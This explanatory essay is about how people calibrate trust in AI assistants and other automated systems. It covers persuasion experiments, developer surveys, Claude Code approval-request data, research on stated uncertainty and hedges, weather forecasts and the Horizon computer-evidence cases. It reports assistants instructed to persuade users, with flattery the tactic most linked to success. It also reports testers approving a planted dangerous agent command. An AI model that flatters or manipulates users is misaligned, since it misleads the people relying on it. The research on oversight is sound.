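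The 61% in the first experiment is harder to justify. These students had just seen the assistant get four out of four questions wrong, and most of them still chose its answer over their own when they were unsure. On a two-choice question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can pick the other answer.

The students who got no feedback noticed some of the bad advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right, compared with 48% when it was wrong. In the second experiment, students also rated the assistant that was always right as making fewer errors. Yet noticing bad advice did not make them more careful in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant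 is unreliable.

Trust in the AI was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. Over all five conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Trust had little room to rise even when an assistant had a perfect record, so feedback mainly lowered trust in assistants that made mistakes. This fits the view that people trust machines by default.

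The results also give some support to the view that people expect machines to be perfect. An AI that got two of the first four questions wrong lost much more influence than a human adviser who did the same. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as more deterministic and so treat its record as a better guide to what it will do next. Another possibility is that human advisers, who often didn't understand the answer they had to defend, explained it too badly to get credit for being right. People did not abandon the AI, though. After two errors, it still persuaded about as many people as a human adviser who had made none.

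The rates of persuasion in these experiments are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the assistants had instructions to persuade, the participants earned nothing for accuracy, and everything happened in one session. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is more convincing because the third experiment assigned people to the two conditions at random, though only students took part in it.

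Holland and Neyedli's participants also got feedback but did not adjust their trust. One difference is that Jones and colleagues' assistants had extreme records, on questions the students had answered confidently. The coloured-squares aid's accuracy changed by only ten percentage points at a time. A drop from 90% to 80% means ten errors instead of five in a block of 50 trials, which is easy to miss unless you are counting.

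### What regular users report

Ryser and colleagues asked users how hallucinations had affected their trust in chatbots. Nearly half (49%) reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a large one. Some of the large losses occurred during the survey, after respondents saw an example of a hallucination. One wrote that now "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This person seems to have trusted chatbots by default and then reacted sharply to a single visible error. One of the views would predict the initial trust, and another would predict the reaction. Most respondents, though, had neither abandoned chatbots nor trusted them completely.

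In the same survey, 38% said they always checked a chatbot's output, 51% said they checked some of it and 11% said they never did. One respondent wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Someone who checks this way will mostly find errors they already suspected. The 38% may be too high, because some people who claimed to check everything also said they accepted summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. People who had given up on chatbots were also probably less likely to answer a survey about using them.

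Programmers get more feedback than most users because they can run the code. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use of AI had grown among the more than 49,000 developers surveyed, while trust in it had fallen. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%. Another Stack Overflow analysis gives a fall from 40% to 29%. ADTmag (2026) reports that 46% of developers distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 3% trusted it highly, though 47% used the tools every day.

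Developers seem to have kept using AI tools even as their trust fell, expecting to correct the output. This suggests that people don't necessarily abandon machines that make mistakes. Developers' most common complaint was about answers that are almost right, such as code that compiles and looks plausible but doesn't do its job. They then have to find the fault, and The Decoder reports that most developers spent more time fixing AI-generated code than they had expected.

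These developers' trust fell during a year when AI models were getting better at programming, so the fall doesn't establish that experience had brought their trust down to the right level. It fits Jones and colleagues' finding that trust starts high and falls when people learn about errors, but developers may also have been giving the tools harder work or expecting more of them, and the people who answered in 2025 were not all the same people as in 2024. A general question about trust also can't show whether someone trusts the tools on the right tasks. A developer who distrusts AI with security code and relies on it for simple tests might be well calibrated and still tick "distrust".

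### What happens to approval requests

Usage records avoid some of the problems with surveys. Anthropic has published data on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code on a user's computer. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

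One reading is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. Another is that an agent that no longer stops to ask will do more things its user wants to interrupt. Users must also interrupt sometimes because they have changed their minds. To tell whether experienced users supervise the agent well, we would need to know how many of its errors they missed. The figures also leave out people who had a bad experience and quit long before their 750th session.

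*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reproduced by The Greek Courier, describes users' shift away from manual approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". It also notes that Claude Code's default settings required users to approve every action. Part of the shift may therefore come from people learning how to change a setting that annoyed them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment the company commissioned that comes closer to testing how people behave after many interactions. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests to run commands. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

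This is consistent with a run of harmless requests teaching people to stop reading them, but habit can explain only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command at the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people are bad at reviewing requests.

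Approving requests without reading them can be reasonable. By the same reasoning as for the students' assistant, after 50 harmless requests in a row the chance that the next one is harmful is 1 in 52, or 1.9%. If a missed error does 100 units of harm and a check takes 3 units of effort, as before, the expected harm from skipping a check is only 1.9 units, so a tester should have stopped reading by then. But a command that deletes a company's database would do harm far greater than 33 times the effort of reading one line, and where that is a risk the tester should keep reading.

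Claude Code's users accept 97% of requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They may be saving their attention for the decisions that matter most, which would be a sensible response to experience. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another one, even if they found no mistake in it, so the two figures don't measure the same skill.

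### Why users rarely learn the right answer

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why feedback as clear as that in their study is uncommon. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so they have trouble spotting mistakes. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. Some historical, political and personal questions never get a settled answer.

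Even when a result arrives quickly, it may depend on too many other things to reveal much about the quality of an AI system's work. Suppose someone uses an assistant to write job applications, and its good letters lead to an interview 10% of the time and its bad ones 7% of the time. A single rejection is then almost no evidence about the quality of the letter. The person would have to send about 1,350 letters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

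People can sometimes judge an adviser without learning the correct answers. Jones and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which people guessed the dates of historical events and worked out which advisers were good without feedback. The participants may have done this by spotting absurd guesses, since someone who dates the US Constitution to 1450 clearly doesn't know much about it. Such answers are harder to spot when an assistant can explain them fluently, and a two-choice question leaves less room for an answer to look absurd.

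Without feedback, people may also judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. Suppose a user is right on 70% of two-choice questions, an assistant is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree 66% of the time. A second assistant that always repeats the user's opinion will agree 100% of the time but be right on only 70% of questions. A user who judges by agreement will rate this less accurate assistant much higher. Jones and colleagues prevented this by having the adviser agree with students on two of the first four questions, whatever its accuracy. They also found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, although they did not test whether flattery caused it.

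Knowing the subject can partly substitute for feedback. In a 2026 analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that sessions succeeded more often when the user knew the field the work was in. Such users can presumably recognise a wrong result, though they may also give better instructions. An accountant who has used an agent ten times could therefore judge its accounts better than a frequent user who knows no accounting. In Gans's model, even someone who gets feedback needs many checks to learn where a system works.

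### When an update moves the errors

What a user learns about a system can go out of date when its developer replaces the model, which happens to many people before they reach their hundredth answer. The two models that did best in Epoch AI's October 2026 tests both had newer versions by the time it published its next results in November.

People's impressions of a system may persist after the system changes. *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* reports that people who had experienced a period of low reliability gave lower estimates of an aid's reliability after it had become highly reliable. The Dalhousie experiments also suggest that impressions persist. The aids in these studies changed without an announcement, whereas a company usually advertises a new model. Advertising might lead people to give the new model another chance or to expect too much of it. Ryser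 and colleagues list the effect of software updates on trust as a question for future research.

An update can do harm even if it makes a system more accurate. The earlier assistant is right 95% of the time, with 8 errors on 800 routine tasks and 42 on 200 harder ones. With the same penalties as before, a user who checks only the harder tasks loses 1.4 units per task. A new version might be right 97% of the time, with only 2 errors on the harder tasks but 28 on a group of 200 routine tasks, such as reading scanned documents, and none on the other 600.

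| Version and what the user checks | Errors missed per 1,000 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, harder tasks | 8 | 1.4 |
| New version, still the harder tasks | 28 | 3.4 |
| New version, scanned documents | 2 | 0.8 |

As long as the user keeps to the old routine, the new version does more than twice as much harm as the old one, though it could be much better for this user. The user's own checks would be misleading, because they would turn up only 2 errors in 200 tasks, down from 42, and the user would probably respond by checking even less. A developer could help by reporting which kinds of task the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, since a single accuracy score doesn't show them.

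## Whether stating uncertainty corrects users' expectations

Users rarely find out which answers were wrong, so an obvious remedy is for AI systems to say when they are unsure. Supporters think people misjudge AI mainly because it sounds equally sure of everything. If the assistant had written "I'm not certain about the notice period", the tenant would probably have looked it up. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) makes this case, citing experiments that link reliable expressions of uncertainty to greater trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

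Sceptics reply that stating a doubt helps only if the doubt is accurate for the case at hand and the user acts on it. If the assistant hedges about the deposit, which it got right, but sounds sure of the notice period, which it got wrong, the tenant will check the wrong clause. A tenant in a hurry may not check anything. Supporters already specify that the stated doubts must be reliable, so the two sides disagree about how reliable those doubts are in practice and what people do with them.

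### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating well. Suppose three assistants each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Right answers | Errors found by checking the 50 least confident answers |
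|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 | 10 on average |
| B | 96% on 50, 64% on the other 50 | 48 and 32 | 18 |
| C | 99% on 50, 90% on the other 50 | 48 and 32 | 18 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue to which answers are wrong, so even an experienced user can only check at random. B is also calibrated, and a user who checks the half of its answers with the lowest confidence finds 18 of the 20 errors. C is badly calibrated, since only 64% of the answers it gives 90% confidence are right, but it is as useful as B to someone who has learned to treat 90% as a warning.

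Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This expected calibration error is zero for A and B and 14.5 percentage points for C. They measure discrimination with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. B has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 18 = 864 of them and ties in 672, so the AUC is (864 + 336)/1,600 = 0.75. C has the same AUC, and A has 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

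### What models know and what users can tell

A language model's internal confidence predicts when it is wrong better than users can by reading its answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this confidence with people's judgments in experiments with 301 participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the model's explanation without seeing these probabilities and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

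The models' confidence had AUCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78, while participants' estimates had AUCs of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that the models' confidence matched their actual accuracy much better than participants' estimates did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated how often the models were right.

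The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People used to more accurate chatbots could easily overestimate the models' accuracy on these questions, so the calibration gap may be smaller in ordinary use. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because lower expectations would not have helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

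In a second set of experiments, each answer came with a statement that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence rose when the wording was surer, but it also rose when the explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. People were no better at spotting errors with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with none (0.57).

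Participants saw these versions at random, so a response could be worded confidently when the model's internal confidence was low. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps were narrower in these responses for all three models. Steyvers thinks developers can train such tools to give explanations that let users gauge uncertainty (UC Irvine, 2025).

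But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one, though outside an experiment they could have looked it up.

Conveying a model's uncertainty honestly may also take more than a change of wording. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A reader who believed this would have doubted a correct answer for a false reason.

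We can estimate the benefit of closing the discrimination gap using the earlier assistant, which is right 95% of the time. With the same penalties as before, checking every answer gives a loss of 3 units per task. We assume that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. The models' confidence has an AUC of 0.75, so the best policy is to check the 550 or so least confident answers in every 1,000, which reduces the loss by a fifth, to 2.4. The participants' own sense of which answers were doubtful has an AUC of 0.59, so the best policy is to check about 930, which reduces the loss by less than 1%, to 2.98.

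Users can also ask a chatbot how sure it is. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Trent Cash and colleagues in which people and four chatbots predicted how well they would do at tasks such as identifying sketches, then estimated how well they had done. Both groups were overconfident at first, but only the people adjusted. Google's Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14. The chatbots tested are now out of date. Despite their overconfidence, Cash recommends asking, because a chatbot that reports low confidence in an answer gives users a good reason to distrust it, though high confidence from a chatbot like that version of Gemini would be little reason to trust an answer.

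### Warnings given in advance

A developer can also warn users before they see any output. In two simulator experiments, people rode in a self-driving car on a motorway. Their trust grew while the car worked, fell after a malfunction and recovered as the car kept working. In the second experiment, some people learned beforehand why the car might malfunction and what its safe mode was like, and their trust did not fall after the malfunction. The soldier-spotting experiments had a similar result.

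Trust can stay steady without being accurate, though. The car's malfunction was low-risk, so people had good reason to keep trusting it. When a chatbot gives no sign that it has made an error, a warning has to make people check its answers, and keeping them calm could make them check less.

The most common warning is a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, point out that users often accept wrong answers despite these notices. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, or may take it as a sign of openness and trust the system more. But Villavicencio and colleagues also cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which statements about a model's limits reduced excessive trust.

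Like assistant A's 80%, a notice that appears under every answer can correct a user's estimate of overall accuracy, but it can't show which answers are wrong. A user who learned from such a notice that the earlier assistant is right only 95% of the time would still have to check every answer.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Hedges can be more specific, because a system can attach them to some answers and not others. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment on hedges with 404 people, who answered eight hard medical questions and could search the web for help. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. People agreed with the AI less and were right more often when some of its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that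 could have been due to chance.

The experimenters hedged a random half of the answers, so a hedge was no evidence that an answer was wrong. The hedges presumably helped by prompting people to look elsewhere, which made sense because the AI was wrong half the time. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 randomly hedged answers would be correct. Users who rejected those answers would reject far more correct ones than wrong ones, whereas checking them would only take time.

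Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this in a simulated trivia task by varying the phrase that introduced the answer. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". Few speakers would intend such a large difference between the last two. A developer who chose phrases by intuition could make a well-calibrated system mislead people.

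*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether hedges need to be accurate. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and an AI system tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones and places its choice where the person can't see. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked whether the AI had chosen the intended piece. When the AI gave only its usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements, and their judgments were no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones (AUC 0.50).

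Another group saw a precise description of each chosen piece, plus a hedge whenever the choice was wrong. They accepted only 36% of wrong placements but still accepted 74% of right ones. Part of this improvement came from the descriptions. The experimenters also knew which placements were wrong and added hedges to exactly those, so the hedges were as accurate as possible.

Poelitz and colleagues then placed the hedges where the AI's own estimates were most uncertain, as a real product would have to do. These estimates identified errors only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55. People still deferred to the hedges, and their decisions did not improve. The researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

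The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes because it reflected only some causes of error. Both errors and uncertainty rose when the person's instructions were vaguer, but when several pieces looked alike, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty barely changed. A user who had seen the AI hedge sensibly about vague instructions might reasonably, but wrongly, have assumed it was right about lookalike pieces when it didn't hedge.

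Stating uncertainty may unavoidably lead people to reject some correct answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of AI output reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. Whether highlighting helps overall depends on how often the system is wrong and how much it matters when people accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

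### Percentages and prompts to check

People disagree about what a percentage means, even though it looks more exact than a phrase. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence scores. Some read a score as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from a source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

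These readings can lead to very different numbers. Suppose each sentence in a ten-sentence lease summary independently has a 90% chance of being right. On average, 90% of the sentences will be right, but the chance that all ten are right is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A developer could truthfully display either figure, but a tenant who thought "90%" applied to the whole summary would greatly overestimate the chance that it was all correct.

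Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each of 5,151 people saw one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers came with a source or a sign of high or low confidence, such as 85% or 30%. High confidence raised people's ratings of accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Ratings were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones by almost exactly the same amount. The experimenters assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so people gave an uninformative sign of confidence about as much weight as everything they could tell from the answer itself.

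The differences between types of label disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Trust then fell by an average of 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right, and a confident error reduced trust more than a hesitant one. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may therefore do better to understate confidence. But if a company hedged about everything to avoid blame, its hedges would become another standing disclaimer.

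More detailed confidence displays have not solved the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the model's confidence, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on the words chosen with the least confidence. Participants' accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

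The displays did change how people behaved. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw only the answers. People who saw scores for each step clicked on the AI's links 32% of the time, compared with 56%. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. But checking did not always help much. One participant who searched the web carefully and felt very confident still got half the answers wrong.

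Villavicencio and colleagues point out that models are often overconfident when wrong, so the displays may have contained little useful information. Shaded words can also reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts, as when a model gives "start" and "begin" similar probabilities.

Other designs try to make people think before they accept an answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks. A prompt called "Assumptions" reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interfaces and found that reflective questions from the AI lowered trust, while showing the AI's confidence changed trust the most. A change in trust is an improvement only if trust was wrong to begin with, so the overreliance result is more useful. The traffic-light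 ratings that helped doctors catch ChatGPT's planted errors are also encouraging, partly because they came from other models rather than ChatGPT.

People can learn to correct for a consistently overconfident AI. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a display of moving dots. The display had equal numbers of each colour, so people could rely only on the AI's stated confidence. They were told after each judgment whether they were right. With an overconfident AI, they judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. They did about as well with an underconfident one. When higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

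Like assistant C's users, these people had an AI whose confidence was badly calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The settings Li and Steyvers used to generate that confidence give an AUC of about 0.998. With an AUC of 0.75, closer to that of the language models Steyvers and colleagues tested, even a perfect learner would have judged only about 68% of the answers correctly. Experience can therefore teach people how often a system is right when it states 90% confidence, but it can't supply information missing from the stated confidence.

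### How people use weather forecasts

Weather forecasts suggest that ordinary people can use probabilities when the probabilities are good. Suppose it costs a town £1,000 to salt its roads and £5,000 to leave them unsalted on an icy night. The town should salt them whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. It can't decide from a forecast low of 1°C alone, because the chance of ice could be 10% or 40%.

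In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) cites an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people made this kind of decision using forecasts of the overnight low. According to the title of their 2012 paper, forecasts that included uncertainty improved decisions and reduced the effects of forecast errors. Supporters of stated uncertainty hope it will have the same benefits in AI.

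People also add some doubt of their own when a forecast states none. Short asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether to close a school, which had to shut if at least 6 inches of snow fell. Each forecast gave a single figure, and following the forecasts led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. In the second experiment, people trusted and followed a forecast less when its figure was close to 6 inches. They apparently understood, without being given a probability, that a small error in such a forecast could change the decision. They also said they trusted everyday weather forecasts fairly highly, although everyone has seen forecasts fail. That trust is hard to reconcile with the idea that people trust only machines they believe to be perfect.

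Forecasts went wrong in the first experiment because the weather was hard to predict, and in the second because the forecasting system had miscalculated. Some forecasts came with raw data, such as humidity and wind direction, but these data could reveal the mistake only in the second experiment. Short found that people's final trust ratings differed between the experiments. There was no clear difference in trust during the task, reliance or accuracy, although we might expect people to forgive errors caused by unpredictable weather more readily than miscalculations.

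Showing people raw data made them trust individual forecasts more in both experiments. In the first, it also made their decisions less accurate. In the second, it led them to follow the forecasts less, but their decisions were not clearly more accurate, and some people found the data confusing. Yet 84% of people in the second experiment preferred forecasts that included the data, so users' preference for extra information is a poor test of whether it helps them.

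Short did not tell participants how reliable the forecasts were. In the second experiment, people whose forecasts were wrong 30% of the time estimated the error rate well, at 32%. Those whose forecasts were wrong 10% of the time estimated it at 18%, and they made worse decisions than if they had always followed the forecast. Telling them the overall error rate might have been enough to help, even though it would not have shown which forecasts were wrong, because following every forecast was a good policy.

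The "85%" under a chatbot's answer often has no fixed meaning for the reader, unlike a forecaster's "30% chance of rain", which the forecaster can compare with the weather on thousands of days. Usually neither the user nor the company finds out whether the chatbot's answer was right. A company could have experts grade a sample of answers at each level of stated confidence and publish the results by subject. A tenant could then see how often answers about leases marked "85%" are correct.

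## How courts treat output from machines that may be wrong

When a prosecutor relies on a machine's output in a criminal trial, the defendant suffers if it is wrong. The prosecutor therefore has less reason to check it than a tenant has to check a lease summary, since the tenant is usually the one harmed by a mistake. Courts need rules about how far to trust a machine's output, and those rules tend to still reflect what lawyers expected of machines when they wrote the rules.

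Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on whether to keep this rule, which ministers summarised there as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

### From section 69 to the presumption

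The law used to require parties who relied on computer evidence to show that it was reliable. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could accept a statement in a computer-produced document only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

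*Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (Elkington, 2024) explains how two decisions of the House of Lords, then the highest court, made section 69 easy to satisfy. In *Shephard*, the judges accepted a store detective's word that the computer that printed the till rolls was reliable, although she was no computer expert. In *McKeown*, the clock on a breath-testing machine was wrong. The judges held that section 69 was about whether a computer was operating properly, and that the magistrates or jury should decide whether its statement was true, recognising that a working machine can give a wrong answer.

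In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It expected courts to extend to computers an older presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly at the relevant time, which saves courts from calling an expert about every clock and speedometer. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, the year the Post Office began installing its Horizon accounting system, and the presumption has applied to computers since 2000.

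The commission foresaw the main danger. It said courts would not allow a conviction merely because the defence had failed to produce evidence of a malfunction "which it was in no position to adduce". But this was only a prediction about how judges would apply the presumption, and it proved wrong.

### Why defendants can rarely rebut it

Under the presumption, the court accepts that the computer was working unless the defendant produces some evidence that it may have malfunctioned. This requirement is called an evidential burden. If the defendant meets it, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working. The presumption does not formally require defendants to prove their innocence, since the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

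Suppose Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, shows that £20,000 is missing from a branch, and the Post Office prosecutes the manager. The manager replies that the computer must be wrong, but a thief would say the same. An error log, or a report of the same fault at another branch, would be much better evidence, but only the Post Office and its software supplier, Fujitsu, have those records. The manager can ask for them, but courts reject "fishing expeditions", or requests made in the hope that something useful will turn up. This makes the logs hard to get, because the manager can't describe the fault precisely without seeing them.

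Even with the logs, the manager would still need to pay an expert to interpret them. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), legal researchers at the universities of Northumbria and Leicester who study the use of AI in criminal justice, conclude in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that the hurdle is low in principle but "unmanageably onerous" in practice.

A court may also be too impressed by a system's general reliability. Suppose an accounting system serves 10,000 branches and produces a false shortfall in one of every 2,000 monthly accounts. It gets 99.95% of accounts right, but over a year it produces 60 false shortfalls. If dishonest managers cause another 60 real ones, half of all the shortfalls are false. The 119,880 accounts that balance never lead to a prosecution, so a court that hears only about the 99.95% accuracy will greatly overestimate how strong the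 evidence is.

### The Horizon convictions

According to Elkington, more than 900 people were convicted of theft and false accounting on the basis of Horizon data between 1999 and 2015. The Ministry of Justice refers to "hundreds" of wrongful convictions. The Post Office had told defendants that nobody else was having the same problems with Horizon. The defendants also did not know that people outside a branch could secretly change its data.

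Individual branch managers failed to prove that Horizon was at fault, but a large joint lawsuit with extensive expert evidence succeeded. In 2019 the judge in that case, Mr Justice Fraser, found that Horizon had defects that could cause unexplained discrepancies in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal relied heavily on evidence from his judgment when it quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

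Some cases are still open. In March 2026 Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the branch managers, told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program. He said the convicted woman had died and her elderly husband faced another long wait, according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

Sources disagree about how much the presumption contributed to these convictions. Lawal and colleagues believe it made them possible, and say that the Post Office and Fujitsu invoked it in court. But *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, reports that nobody had quoted the presumption in a branch manager's case, as far as its author knew. Both could be partly right, because a presumption saves the prosecution from having to prove something and so can affect a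 trial without anyone mentioning it.

### Would disclosure have been enough?

When the government opened its call for evidence in January 2025, it blamed the convictions on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" by the people who ran the prosecutions. The Ministry of Justice's announcement of the review, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, adds that changing the presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court, but accepts that a change could help defendants challenge computer evidence.

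Elkington agrees that proper disclosure could have prevented the convictions, but doubts that section 69 would have prevented them. After *Shephard* and *McKeown*, a court would have asked little more than whether the Horizon terminals were working, and they were. The Post Office and Fujitsu also assured courts that Horizon was robust, and could presumably have given the same assurance under section 69. Elkington would instead make it a crime to withhold evidence collected for a prosecution. She also wants digital evidence to have guidelines like the *Turnbull* warning, in which judges caution juries that eyewitnesses can be mistaken.

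This is a strong argument against bringing back the old section 69, but a weaker one against requiring prosecutors to show that the output is reliable. Disclosure helps only if defendants know what to ask for and can afford to have someone examine it, and Elkington acknowledges both problems. The presumption also gives prosecutors less reason to look for faults. If they had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable, they would have needed to ask Fujitsu about the system's known errors.

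Elkington describes a proposal by Paul Marshall and colleagues that combines the two approaches. If a defendant had reasonable grounds for questioning computer evidence, the prosecution would first have to disclose known bugs, security processes and system audits. If these revealed a problem, the prosecution would then have to prove that it could not have affected the evidence. Even this might not have prevented the Horizon convictions, as Marshall and colleagues concede, because someone determined to lie can get around most disclosure rules.

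A *Turnbull*-style warning might make jurors more cautious about computers in general, but it wouldn't help them judge whether this particular shortfall is false. The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness.

### From the call for evidence to the House of Lords

Ministers from both main parties have worried that a stricter rule would slow trials. In 2022 a Conservative justice minister said there were no plans to review the presumption that computers work correctly. In April 2024 the same government argued that changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors, because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. Baroness Kidron drew the opposite conclusion in later debates recorded by Parallel Parliament. If computer evidence is going to be so pervasive, she asked, "how can we allow it to remain above the law?"

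Section 69 did make trials longer and more expensive when someone raised it, so the worry about delay has some basis. The call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of fraud-detection programs. Evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, would stay under the presumption.

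This would exempt most everyday evidence, but the boundary is hard to draw. A breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor's output. Elkington points out that security cameras can use algorithms to fill in missing parts of an image, so a picture may be partly recorded and partly generated. A court might have to investigate how a device worked before deciding whether it could presume that the device was working.

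On 11 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported it (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). Chakrabarti argued that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases, and that a lone defendant can't "look in the black box" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*). She withdrew the amendment but asked the government to accept it or offer an alternative before the bill's next stage.

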